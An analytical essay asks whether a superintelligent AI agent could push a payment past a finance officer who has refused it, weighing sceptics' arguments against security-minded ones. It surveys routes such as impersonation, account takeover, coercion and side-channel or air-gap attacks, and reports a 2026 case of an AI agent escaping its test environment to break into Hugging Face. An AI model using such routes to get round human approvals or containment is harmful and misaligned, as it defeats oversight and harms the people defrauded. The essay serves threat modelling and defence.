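# Friction, access and detection as limits on an AI's ability to get round a person's defences

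## What it means to get round a person's defences

A person's defences are whatever stops others from getting an outcome that she would refuse. Some belong to her, such as her judgement and her habits. Others surround her, such as the lock on the office door, the password on her account, the colleague who checks her work, her employer's rules and the law. Getting round these defences means reaching the outcome in spite of them, and a route is any sequence of actions that does this. Burglars, fraudsters and spies look for routes, and researchers now ask how well an AI could do the same. They also ask whether a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, could get round anyone's defences.

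Much of the worry about AI and influence concerns persuasion, which means changing what a person believes or wants by saying things to her. An AI that fails to persuade her can still try to change her surroundings. Opinions differ on how much this would achieve. Sceptics doubt that intelligence alone gets much done in the world, and Kevin Kelly calls the contrary belief, that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone, "thinkism". Their opponents see a person as a system with weaknesses that a wide enough search will find. The two sides disagree about leverage, the ability to change what happens in the world, as distinct from the ability to work out what would change it.

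### A finance officer who has refused

Suppose a company cannot make a certain payment until its finance officer approves it. She has looked at the payment and refused. Colleagues and the supplier have tried to persuade her, but nothing anyone says will change her answer. An AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps rather than only answering questions, is working to make the payment go through. It makes no difference to her whether a criminal set the agent this task or its operator gave it a broader goal and the payment is a step towards it.

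Companies put people in her position because a payment is easier to stop than to recover. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that the US government's auditor writes for federal agencies, likewise gives priority to preventive controls. Criminals constantly target people in this position. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates someone whose payment instructions a company usually follows, or takes over that person's email account. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, put losses from this crime at $3 billion in 2025. CyberScoop reported from the FBI's data that most of the money left by wire transfer.

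A reviewer's refusal holds only under certain conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what she needs for her approval to mean anything: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse or stop the action. Only competence depends wholly on her, so an AI that cannot influence her judgement can still try to control what information she receives, how long she has to review it, and whether her refusal stops the action.

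### Routes that leave her mind unchanged

In general terms, the agent might try any of these:

- acting in her name, so that the bank receives an approval she never gave;
- altering what she sees, so that she approves one thing and the bank carries out another;
- taking over a device or account, and with it the powers that go with her login;
- going to someone who can overrule her, such as the finance director;
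- coercing her by threat;
- making her approval unnecessary, for instance through a change in the company's rules that takes the payment out of her hands.

These methods overlap. Taking over her account is usually a way to act in her name, and going over her head may involve persuading somebody else. In every case, she would still say no if someone told her the facts afterwards and left her free to answer.

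Banks already divide fraud in roughly this way. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the trade body for British banks, calls a fraud unauthorised when a third party makes the payment without the account holder's authority, and authorised when a criminal tricks the holder into sending the money herself. In 2025 its members recorded 3.81 million unauthorised cases, with losses of £703.4 million, and 248,070 authorised ones, with losses of £576.4 million. Going round the holder was about fifteen times as common as tricking her, but the average loss was about £184 a case, compared with £2,300. Nearly all the unauthorised cases involved payment cards, so they are weak evidence about a company's finance desk. The division is also imperfect, because criminals often get the one-time passcode that protects a card by tricking its owner, who has then been deceived even though she never agreed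 to the payment.

Coercion and deception sit on the border of persuasion. A threat is something that a person says to her, and in one sense it changes what she wants, since she now prefers signing to whatever would follow if she did not. Yet she thinks no better of the payment than before, and she would withdraw her signature once the threat was gone. That is reason enough to count coercion as a route. It has an obvious drawback for the attacker, because she knows that somebody is attacking her and can tell others. Extortion was the second most commonly reported internet crime in the FBI's 2025 figures, according to CyberScoop, but the recorded losses came to $122.5 million, about a twenty-fifth of those from business email compromise. (People who pay up may of course keep quiet about it.)

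Deception is harder to classify because it can either bypass a person's judgement or change it. Suppose an employee who approves payments has turned down a supplier. If someone alters her screen so that a payment to that supplier appears as the monthly rent, she approves it without changing her opinion of the supplier. If a caller with forged references instead convinces her that the supplier is sound, she has changed her mind on false grounds, which is persuasion by lying.

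UK Finance draws a similar distinction within authorised fraud. In "malicious redirection", the payer means to pay a legitimate payee but the money goes to a criminal. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money goes to the payee she intended, but she has believed a false story about them. Checking that the payee's name matches the account may catch a redirected payment, but it does little to protect a payer who already believes in the payee. Redirection made up just under a quarter of authorised losses in 2025, down from over half in 2020. These categories only roughly fit the finance officer's case, because redirection also includes calls from people posing as the police or the payer's bank, which work by persuading the payer.

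### Access, target knowledge, time and detection

Whichever route the agent takes, it needs access, meaning a working channel to whatever it has to change. That may be an account, a device, a room, or someone who can act there. An AI that could predict every move the officer will make on Monday, but had no login and nobody to act on its advice, could not move any money. Sienicki and Sienicki say more generally that cognitive capability does not automatically confer physical, economic or institutional power. They add that even a text-only interface gives indirect influence when people rely on its output.

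The agent also needs target knowledge, which is accurate, current information about the particular person and her surroundings. It has to know who can overrule this officer, what an ordinary payment looks like at this company, and whether she is on leave this week, as well as how finance departments work in general.

Time limits the agent because it has to complete the route while the outcome is still possible. The supplier's offer may lapse first, or she may change her password. However fast the agent thinks, some steps also depend on how quickly other people act, such as how long the director takes to answer his email.

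Detection means that someone notices the attempt, and it limits the attempt only if someone responds in time. If the officer sees that a payment has gone out in her name, noticing it saves the company's money only if the bank can still recall the payment.

All four played a part in a theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. According to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*, thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York nearly three dozen requests to pay out $951 million of the country's reserves. They had access through the bank's own credentials for SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. They had gathered target knowledge, probably over weeks inside the bank's systems, according to a Reuters report relayed by SC Magazine. They also misspelled "Foundation" as "Fandation" in a payee's name. Deutsche Bank, which was routing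 the money, asked about the name, and Bangladesh Bank stopped that payment.

Delays helped the thieves. Bank staff tried all weekend to reach New York by telephone and found nobody there, according to Financial Advisor. On Monday they discovered messages sending $101 million to the Philippines and Sri Lanka, and sent out stop orders. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that, according to the Philippine anti-money-laundering agency, a bank branch there had allowed withdrawals despite the requests to stop. When the Philippine bank put the accounts on hold, $68,305 was left of the $81 million sent to the Philippines.

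Sienicki and Sienicki divide a response into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and note that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands it. In Bangladesh, a weekend was enough to interrupt the response.

A person can also notice an attempt without knowing who is behind it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source, which became clear only when the two companies' investigations came together. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to distinguish stopping an agent's actions from tracing the account behind it. According to the paper, agents leave many of the same traces as people because they use the same accounts and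 networks. The finance officer only needs to stop the payment, but preventing the agent from trying again next week may also require tracing the account.

### Friction, and how strong a bound can be

Friction is the cost, delay and chance of failure that each real-world step adds to a plan. Even steps that look trivial, such as spelling a payee's name, add some friction.

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for an international standard on testing the security of computer products, scores an attack on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. A higher total means a more demanding attack. The window of opportunity covers both how much access the attack needs and the risk that someone will notice prolonged access. The scale was made for products, not people, but it is useful here because it distinguishes limits that make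 an attack harder from limits that prevent it.

A hard limit is one that nothing can pass. The manual gives no score when the window of opportunity is "none", because the attack cannot work in that setting. In its example, an attack needs two weeks, but the owner changes the secret key every week. The finance officer is protected in the same way if the supplier's offer expires on Friday and the agent's route would take until the following Wednesday. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, describes a smartcard version of the scale with a similar entry, "not practical", for attacks that nobody could exploit in useful time.

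Such limits can be overcome. An attacker who could do two weeks' work in five days would finish before the weekly key change. The manual also describes guards whose regular patrols would find an intruder within the two weeks, and warns that the reasoning fails for a product that attackers can reach over a network.

An attacker with enough resources can overcome a defence that only makes attacks harder, and one resource can often replace another. Common Criteria notes that expertise or equipment may substitute for time. An attack that needs six months (17 points), an expert (6), public information (0), less than a day's access (1) and standard equipment (0) scores 24, which counts as high. If the six months are cut to a day, the same attack scores 7, which counts as basic. The manual warns that its values are not mathematically proven, but they illustrate the trade-off fairly well. Expertise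 can contribute at most 8 of the 57 points that a workable attack can score. A superintelligence that brought only expertise would therefore reduce the difficulty a little, but if that expertise also reduced the time, knowledge and equipment needed, it could remove most of the difficulty.

The chance of failure grows with each step in a route. If a route has ten independent steps and each works nine times in ten, the whole route works about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Five independent tries at 35 per cent give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, provided that failures have no consequences.

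Detection can stop an agent from trying again after a failure. If a single try succeeds with probability q, and a failed try has probability d of provoking a response that ends the attempt, then an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped will succeed with probability q / (q + d(1 − q)). When q is 35 per cent, the agent's overall chance of success is 84 per cent if one failure in ten ends the attempt, 52 per cent if half of them do, and 35 per cent if every failure does.

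The thieves in the Bangladesh case sent many payment requests, so only a few had to succeed. A source close to the bank told Fortune (2016) that the New York Fed paid 5 of 35 resubmitted requests and stopped the rest. Those five moved a large sum, but the unusual number of requests also led the Federal Reserve to alert Bangladesh.

Much of the dispute about AI is over whether friction, access and detection are each a hard limit, a cost or a chance of failure. Access, for example, looks like a hard limit if the company approves payments only on an unconnected machine in a locked room, at least until someone with a key is willing to help. It is a cost if an attacker can buy a working login, and a chance of failure if every attempt to get one might alert a colleague. Two people can agree on everything about the officer's company as it stands and still disagree about what a superintelligence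 could do there, because one thinks an obstacle is a hard limit and the other thinks it is a cost.

### Three claims that people confuse

Arguments on the subject often slide between three claims:

- An AI can do anything.
- An AI can get round this person.
- An AI can get round most people at acceptable cost.

An AI needs only one route that works to push a payment past a finance officer. Finding one task that an AI cannot do would refute the claim that it can do anything, but it would not make the officer any safer.

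Whether an AI can get round this person's defences depends on the details of her surroundings. Hard limits protect her completely only if every route has one; a perfectly secure login doesn't help if the director can release the payment. Friction protects her only if getting past it is more trouble than the payment is worth to the attacker. Weeks of preparation were worthwhile for Bangladesh's reserves but would not be for a small invoice.

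The claim about most people needs evidence about a population and a view of what cost is acceptable. Fraud figures give an idea of what human criminals accept. UK Finance reports that British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, which UK Finance credits partly to passcodes and similar checks. Yet there were 44 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2018, the peak year for losses, while total losses were only 11 per cent lower. Friction reduced what criminals took from each victim, and they made up much of the difference by robbing more people. An AI that made each attempt cheaper could take even less from each victim and target more people. It could then get round a great many people without ever getting past a finance officer whose company has closed the routes around her.

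## The sceptical case that intelligence alone gives little leverage

Sceptics doubt that an AI would get much done simply by being cleverer, though they accept that intelligence is useful and many expect machines to have more of it than people do. Most of them were considering larger feats than a single payment, such as ending death or taking over the world, so their case needs some adapting before it applies to the finance officer.

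### Results take work as well as thought

The technology writer Kevin Kelly introduced the word "thinkism" in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He was answering people who expected a singularity, a burst of progress that begins when machines smarter than humans start to design still smarter ones. One of their essays described an AI that takes over the internet's spare computing power in hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours more, emails orders to laboratories and has a working nanotechnology device within days. Kelly imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

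Kelly thinks the story confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading everything published about cells and thinking about it, because the answer isn't there yet and someone has to run experiments to find it. As he puts it, "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take time, because a cell's metabolism doesn't speed up when the experimenter thinks faster.

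He restated the case in 2017, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, and responded at more length to the objection that an AI could run its experiments in simulation. He argued that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out, and that somebody must check the results against the real thing, at the speed the real thing runs. A model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He also argued that thinking hard about intelligence would not be enough to build a smarter AI, because AI research takes trial and error too.

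Kelly's position is more modest than his titles suggest. In both essays he accepts that a super AI would speed up science, but he rules out instant results. In the second he admits that he could be wrong. Even the scenario he mocks is not pure thinkism, since its AI places orders and waits for a courier. Both sides agree that thought must be combined with work, but they disagree about how much work is needed and how long it takes.

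Events so far support Kelly on this point. The economist Noah Smith notes on his blog, Noahpinion, that in 2026 an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, and he thinks people have now built machines smarter than themselves. Yet most people live much as they did before, productivity growth is decent but not amazing, and long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. This is good evidence against an overnight transformation but poor evidence about the finance officer, because a theft can succeed without showing up in productivity figures.

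### Two cats and a flock of emus

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski describes an AI that lacks any means of making others do what it wants, whereas Kelly's AI lacks facts. Cegłowski illustrates this with examples of animals.

An AI might know exactly what has to happen and still have no way to bring it about. Cegłowski illustrates this with Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour, and could even give up physics to study cats, but he can't make the cat go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski expects some listeners to call this cheating because Hawking was disabled. He replies that an AI would also start out without a body, on a server, and would have to talk to people to get what it wants.

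Einstein had a body that could wrestle a cat, and Cegłowski describes him as burly and muscular. He had all the access he needed, but his intelligence would still give him no advantage. If he won, he would win by brute force, which has nothing to do with physics or any kind of intellect, and the cat might do well against him.

Cegłowski uses the example of the emus to answer the objection that groups of people with technology do better than one man with a cat. In the 1930s Australia sent soldiers with truck-mounted machine guns to kill emus that were troubling farmers. In Cegłowski's telling, the emus won without needing to outthink the army, because they avoided pitched battles and scattered too widely for it to deal with them.

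Matthew Gray replied in 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He argues that in a modern economy an internet connection is enough for an AI to act in the world. Software already trades shares, and an AI could open email accounts, make telephone calls and hire freelancers. It could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to put a cat in a carrier. Given time, Einstein could train his cat with rewards instead of wrestling it. Gray's main point, though, is that people, unlike cats, cooperate and act on abstract ideas, so someone with only a text channel can persuade, hire or blackmail them.

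Gray is right about Cegłowski's example, in which Hawking can't talk his cat into a carrier. It works only if nobody else is around to pick up the cat, and "sitting on a server" no longer means being unable to act. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had no body. The example also has a problem as an argument about defences, because it describes a failure of persuasion, and the finance officer's case already assumes that persuasion has failed. Her case depends on whether some other method works.

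Hiring helpers is still harder than Gray makes it sound. Almost anyone can carry a cat, but only a few people can release a company's payment, and they have good reason to ask why a stranger wants it released. Blackmail also alerts the victim that something is wrong. Part of the Einstein's cat argument still holds too. If a route depends on getting a device past a guard, intelligence alone will not get it past, although it may help find an unguarded route.

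Gray responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People first fought rats with clubs and cats, then with traps, poison and birth control. The argument seems to hold for rats, which can't call for outside help after the first trap. But a company can change its locks and call its bank after an attacker's first failure, so the attacker may not get a second encounter.

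The army's failure to clear a whole population of emus is also an odd model for an attack on one finance officer, because shooting a single bird is easier and she works at a known desk. The comparison fits her surroundings better, since her defences are spread over colleagues, a bank and the law, and an attacker may have to deal with several of them at once. A criminal who doesn't care whom he robs has an easier job than the soldiers, because he needs only one victim, who can be anyone.

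### Power comes from tools, authority and trust

An AI that beats everyone at chess has shown what intelligence can do when it already has access and knowledge of its target, but an attacker would have to obtain much of this. Games have nonetheless encouraged the idea that the cleverer side gets its way. A chess move takes effect as soon as the player makes it, the whole board is visible, and the opponent can't shut the player out after a bad opening. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out that a chess program can look many moves ahead because chess is deterministic and hides nothing, whereas people in the real world often have to decide on limited information.

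In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replace the concept of intelligence with capability and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Humans today differ little in their biology from their distant ancestors, yet their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. People with similar brains can therefore have very little power or a great deal, depending on their circumstances.

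Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of superintelligence as a two-step argument, in which growing capability brings an AI more power and more power leads to a loss of human control. People who hold that fear tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on giving powerful AIs safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would try to prevent it by giving each system only the permissions it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later piece for their newsletter, they add that many limits on an AI's power "are (and should be)" external to it. An AI cannot remove such limits by improving its own design.

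The words "and should be" make this partly a forecast and partly advice, which a company may not take. A company that gives an agent broad permissions over its finance system has already handed over much of the power that Narayanan and Kapoor would withhold. They also put little faith in people like the finance officer as a safeguard against AI. They warn that if a human has to approve everything an AI does, the human either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a cheaper and less safe arrangement. Their confidence that AI will not greatly outdo humans also concerns humans who have AI to help them, whereas the officer may be working alone on a Friday afternoon without that help.

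The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Somebody pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. It would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since, as Patel notes, physicists do not run the world.

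Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together. Trump, in his view, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel concludes that intelligence benefits societies much more than the individuals who have it.

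His dilemma about definitions is real. If intelligence means getting what one wants, then a superintelligence has leverage by definition. If it means abstract reasoning, somebody has to show that reasoning brings leverage. The sense of superintelligence used here falls between the two. Such a system would excel at planning and negotiation as well as physics, but those skills alone do not put anyone in office.

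Patel's account of power fits rulers better than thieves. A ruler needs millions of people to accept his authority for years, while an attacker who wants to release one payment needs one system to accept him as an authorised user for a few minutes. Stolen logins are valuable because they carry their owners' authority and others trust them. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank had no authority themselves, but they had credentials that the New York Fed trusted.

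Patel argues, against the singularity story, that a single AI will not simply outthink the world. He doesn't offer this as reassurance. He grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means.

Cegłowski also makes a version of the social argument. He points out that the castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* include a brilliant professor but never build a boat, and that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip. Gray replies that computers are well suited to shared intelligence, since one rack of servers could hold whole villages of Einsteins, and anything one of them learned would quickly pass to the rest. This addresses the shortage of minds but not the missing chip factory. A better reply is that the factories,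 banks and couriers already exist for an AI on the internet, though it needs somebody to let it use them.

### A ceiling on intelligence itself

The arguments so far are compatible with intelligence growing without limit. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, doubts that it will. In posts from March 2026 quoted by Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means, roughly, that intelligence measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations, and that no mind can be more than perfectly efficient. On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, in that further polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

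In an invented example, a perfect mind scores 100 and the best humans score 90. If each new generation of AI closes half of the remaining gap, the next scores are 95, 97.5 and 98.75, and the gains keep shrinking. Chollet accepts that smart humans are not quite at the upper bound of intelligence, and that machines will also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He thinks people can get most of these advantages too by using external tools.

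In 2017 Kelly asked what evidence there was that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has questioned whether humans are at that limit, since there was no particular reason for evolution on the African savannah to bring them to the maximum at tasks such as forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose views on forecasting he was criticising, reply that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology. A trained team with polls and computers can predict an election about as well as the data allow, which a savannah-dweller could not have done.

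The Jacobian conjecture counts against the view that people, even with their tools, are close to the limit in mathematics. Mathematicians had computers for most of those 87 years and did not find the answer. Chollet could reply that the AI succeeded through speed and memory, which he counts separately from intelligence. That would save his claim but make it less relevant here, because the finance officer is no better off if the AI that robs her relies on speed and memory rather than intelligence.

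Leverage can also keep rising substantially as intelligence nears a ceiling, because small improvements in each step of a plan add up. If the invented scores are also the percentage chances of completing each of the ten independent steps in the earlier route, the whole route works about 35 per cent of the time at a score of 90, as before. That rises to 60 per cent at 95, about 78 per cent at 97.5 and about 88 per cent at 98.75. This assumption is generous to intelligence, because in practice many steps fail for reasons that no amount of intelligence would fix, such as a director being on holiday, so the real gains would be smaller.

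Running many copies of an AI can also make up for limits on the intelligence of each one. Smith suspects that Chollet may be right about individual minds, but he thinks AI could still matter enormously because people can run as many copies as they have computers for. If an agent had a 1 per cent chance of getting past any one finance officer and tried 100 officers at different companies, with independent chances, it would have a 63 per cent chance of getting past at least one. This would threaten finance officers as a group much more than it would threaten a particular officer, who could notice the first few attempts and stop them.

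A limit on what a mind can predict also doesn't limit what it can do to the same degree. A reply to the LessWrong forum post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gives the example of weather, which people cope with partly through better forecasts but also by finding ways to manage whatever weather comes. An attacker who cannot predict how the officer will respond can likewise prepare for several responses.

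### The argument in steps

No single sceptic makes the whole of the following argument, but it combines their main points:

1. To get an outcome in the world, an agent has to act there. Knowing which action would work is not enough.
2. Successful action takes things other than intelligence, such as access, facts that reasoning cannot supply, time, and often force or other people's cooperation.
3. An agent does not get these things by becoming more intelligent.
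4. Intelligence has an upper limit, and the best humans with their tools are close enough to it that further gains will be small.
5. Therefore an AI much more intelligent than people would not have much more leverage than they have.

Kelly supplies most of the first two premises, and Cegłowski's animals illustrate them. The third comes from Patel and from Narayanan and Kapoor, and the fourth from Chollet. The first two premises are true, and even people who fear superintelligence accept them, as Gray does when he has his AI hire someone to fetch the cat. The fourth is unproven, and even if it were true, it would not be enough to establish the conclusion, as the ten-step route shows.

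That leaves the third premise, which could mean either that intelligence is not the same as having access, money or authority, or that intelligence doesn't help an agent acquire them. The first reading is obviously true, but it supports only the weak conclusion that a mind sealed off from the world can't affect it. The sceptics need the second reading for their conclusion to reassure anyone, and that reading is false as a general rule. People regularly earn money through intellectual work and use it to pay for help. A clever enough agent might also find a software flaw that gives it access directly. Gray says that before he felt much more sympathy for Cegłowski's side, he would have to give up several beliefs, including that more computational ability leads to more power, other things being equal.

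Patel's examples show that intelligence can bring very little power, as it did for Trevithick, but they do not show that it brings none. His examples are also all human beings, who differ from one another in intelligence far less than a superintelligence would differ from them, so they are weak evidence of how much power a much larger advantage would bring.

### From curing disease to getting past a person

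Even if the sceptics were right about scientific discovery, their argument would apply to the finance officer only if getting round a person's defences were like curing ageing, in that the attacker mainly lacked something that thinking could not supply and that he could not get in time. Kelly never claims this. His essays are about science, and he says only that nobody need worry about a singularity.

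The comparison is weak when it comes to knowledge. Nobody knows how to stop a cell from ageing, so nobody can learn it by reading alone. But plenty of people already know who can overrule the finance officer and which suppliers her company pays. An attacker may find it hard to get those facts from people or their files, but he doesn't need to make a scientific discovery. Reading other people's correspondence could be most of his research.

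Calendar time is less of an obstacle too. A study of human ageing may take decades, whereas a company approves payments in hours or days. The agent still has to wait for people to answer their email, and preparation can be slow. The thieves in the Bangladesh case began about a year before they sent their payment requests, though that is still much less time than research on ageing can take.

Getting round a person's defences may not take a breakthrough, since criminals of presumably ordinary intelligence already make good money from business email compromise. This also gives the sceptical case some support. If ordinary intelligence is enough, perhaps criminals run short of labour, logins and nerve before they run short of intelligence, though an AI could certainly supply the labour.

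The finance officer is better protected than a cell in one respect, because she may learn from an attack that fails. She can then warn her colleagues and change her password, which makes the attacker's knowledge of her out of date. A biologist whose experiment on a cell fails has learned something and can try again without the cell noticing. Kelly says intelligence cannot do without trial and error, but that method is much more dangerous to use on someone who can respond.

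*Automatic Authorities* (2024), a paper on AI and power, distinguishes "power to", roughly the ability to bring about results, from "power over" another party. Kelly's essays and Narayanan and Kapoor's definition concern "power to". Getting past the finance officer takes a very small amount of "power over" one person, which someone can have without much "power to". Her director, for example, can release the payment even if he cannot cure a cold.

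So the extra premise fails as a general rule, although it may hold at particular companies, such as one that releases payments only from a computer kept offline in a locked room. That protection comes from how the company has arranged its payments, and it would disappear if somebody connected the computer to the network for convenience.

### Why "not omnipotent" does not mean "cannot get round her"

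An AI would not have to be all-powerful to threaten the finance officer. Sceptical essays often end by rejecting the idea of a godlike AI. Kelly compares the superhuman AI to Superman, and Cegłowski calls belief in it a religion. They may well be right that no all-powerful AI will exist, but an AI that could not achieve nuclear fusion in a day might still have the finance director's password.

To show that the person is safe, a sceptic would have to find, in every route to the payment, a step that the AI could not complete in time or without someone stopping it. The cat examples cannot do this, because each shows only one method failing. The sceptic's opponent needs just one complete route, but cannot assume that it exists merely because nobody has ruled it out. If only three people can release a payment and only one machine can send it, there may be few enough routes to check them all.

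## The opposing case that a wide enough search finds a way

Opponents agree that an attacker needs a complete route, but they expect a superintelligence to find one. They see the finance officer and her surroundings as one system with very many parts, including her attention, her telephone, the payment software, the cleaner's keys, the director's holidays and the bank's procedure for urgent transfers. A route can run through any combination of these parts. Her company guards against the combinations its staff have thought of, and a better searcher will find others.

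An attacker who tries enough routes can be likely to find one open, even if each is very unlikely to be. Suppose he can think of 300 routes, each with a 1 per cent chance of being open. If those chances are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one route is open (1 − 0.99^300). Independence matters as much as the number of routes, though. Suppose every route ends at the same door, staff forget to lock it one day in twenty, and on such a day each route works one time in five. Each route still has a 1 per cent chance, but the attacker's overall chance on any given day stays at 5 per cent, however many more routes he thinks of. A wide search therefore does most damage where defences are scattered, as most people's are.

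The view also depends on the searcher being more capable than people. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2025) argues that the human level is not a ceiling on AI capabilities, whereas Chollet thinks the ceiling on intelligence is not far above that level.

### Thinking like an attacker

The thinking behind this view comes from computer security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier contrasts engineers, who ask how to make a thing work, with security people, who ask how to make it fail. When he read about SmartWater, a liquid that people put on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of putting his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and reporting them stolen. In this attack the liquid works as intended, and the police, who were part of the owner's defence, end up helping the attacker.

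Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher as a student in the 1970s and believed that no intelligence agency could break it. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, as an easy exercise in codebreaking. A person's failure to think of an attack is weak evidence that a defence is secure. This weakens the case of any sceptic whose only argument is that he can't see how an AI would get round a person's defences.

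Security is harder than most engineering because a defender needs a design that defeats every attack, including those nobody has described, while a bridge builder needs only one design that stands up. Surviving every attack so far doesn't prove that a design will survive the next. Adding more defences doesn't always help either. German engineers gave the Enigma cipher machine an extra part that scrambled each letter further, but it also meant that the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which helped the codebreakers. Similarly, a company that lets a second manager approve payments when the usual officer is away gives attackers a second account to target.

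Still, designers are advised to presume that every lock is faulty because wrongly suspecting a sound one wastes only an afternoon. That advice isn't evidence of how often locks fail, which can only be learned by counting failures.

### A quiz about the impossible

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gives the liveliest statement of the view in *Can a Superintelligence Do THAT?*, a dialogue he posted on LessWrong in 2026. It comes from drafts he wrote in 2024 and cut from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence. In the dialogue, a quiz show host describes a feat and asks two contestants, Soberskeptic and Oldhand, whether a superintelligence could do it. Soberskeptic tends to give the sensible answer of no, and the host tends to reply that it has already happened. For example, the host asks for the smallest solar-powered factory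 that could copy itself from raw materials, and Soberskeptic guesses about ten metres across. The host points out that a tree is such a factory, and Oldhand adds that some algae cells are little more than a thousandth of a millimetre wide.

Yudkowsky argues from precedent. A careful person calls a feat impossible because he can't see how to do it, and then human researchers do it with ordinary equipment. Not seeing how to do something is therefore weak evidence that it can't be done, and weaker still if the one doing it would be far cleverer than the researchers. He made a similar point years earlier in his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, where he observes that people who call something impossible rarely have a proof and usually mean that they see no way to do it.

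This is a sound warning against overconfidence, but the finance officer can't learn from it how likely an attack is to succeed. Oldhand more or less concedes this when he says that, with one exception, the quiz has covered what clever humans and natural selection have managed, and that its purpose is to break a habit of thought.

Oldhand answers no only to a question about travelling much faster than light. Physics seems to forbid it, and he argues that if anyone anywhere could do it, the universe would look full by now. That second reason is weak if life is extremely rare. Oldhand also accepts the limits of mathematics, although they protect less than Soberskeptic hopes. If someone proved that a program could never write to a certain part of a computer's memory, Oldhand thinks a superintelligence running as that program could do it anyway, because the proof assumes that the chip behaves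 as designed, and researchers have shown that memory chips sometimes don't. Similarly, a company could prove that its software never releases a payment without two approvals, but the proof would not rule out someone giving one of those approvals with a password that a director keeps on a note beside his screen.

### A power light and an isolated computer

The quiz opens by asking whether a superintelligence could learn a device's secret key, the number it uses to sign messages, by filming its power light. Soberskeptic scoffs, but *Video-Based Cryptanalysis* (Nassi, Iluz and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had already recovered two keys from video. They recovered one from a smart card, using a security camera 16 metres from the card reader, and the other from a phone, by filming the light on speakers that shared a USB hub with it.

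If the finance officer approves payments with a smart card, anyone who has its key can sign in her name. But the attack was demanding. The attacker had to be in the room with a phone, or control a suitable internet-connected camera with a clear view of the light. According to Schneier on Security's *Power LED Side-Channel Attack* (2023), the recording took 65 minutes, the card reader had to run the whole time, and at the longest range the room lights had to be off. An officer who approves a handful of payments a day uses her card for seconds at a time. The attack also worked only if the device's cryptographic software had a particular kind of flaw. Nassi and colleagues recommend up-to-date software as the best protection against both attacks, though they can't rule out flaws that nobody has found yet. Schneier, who is practised at imagining failures, did not expect anyone to use this method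 to recover real-world keys soon.

Oldhand gives a superintelligence only a 10 per cent chance of success against a randomly chosen device with a secret key and a power light. Nassi and colleagues found at least six vulnerable card readers on sale from five manufacturers. This shows that the weakness was not confined to one product, but not what share of card readers have it.

The host also asks whether stripping a computer down to little more than its processor and memory, with no network connection, ports or speakers, would stop a superintelligence inside from communicating with the outside world. Guri, Kachlon and colleagues (2015), in *GSMem*, had already made an isolated computer send data to an ordinary mobile phone between 1 and 5.5 metres away, and to a dedicated receiver more than 30 metres away. They needed malicious software on the computer, and also on the phone when they used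 one.

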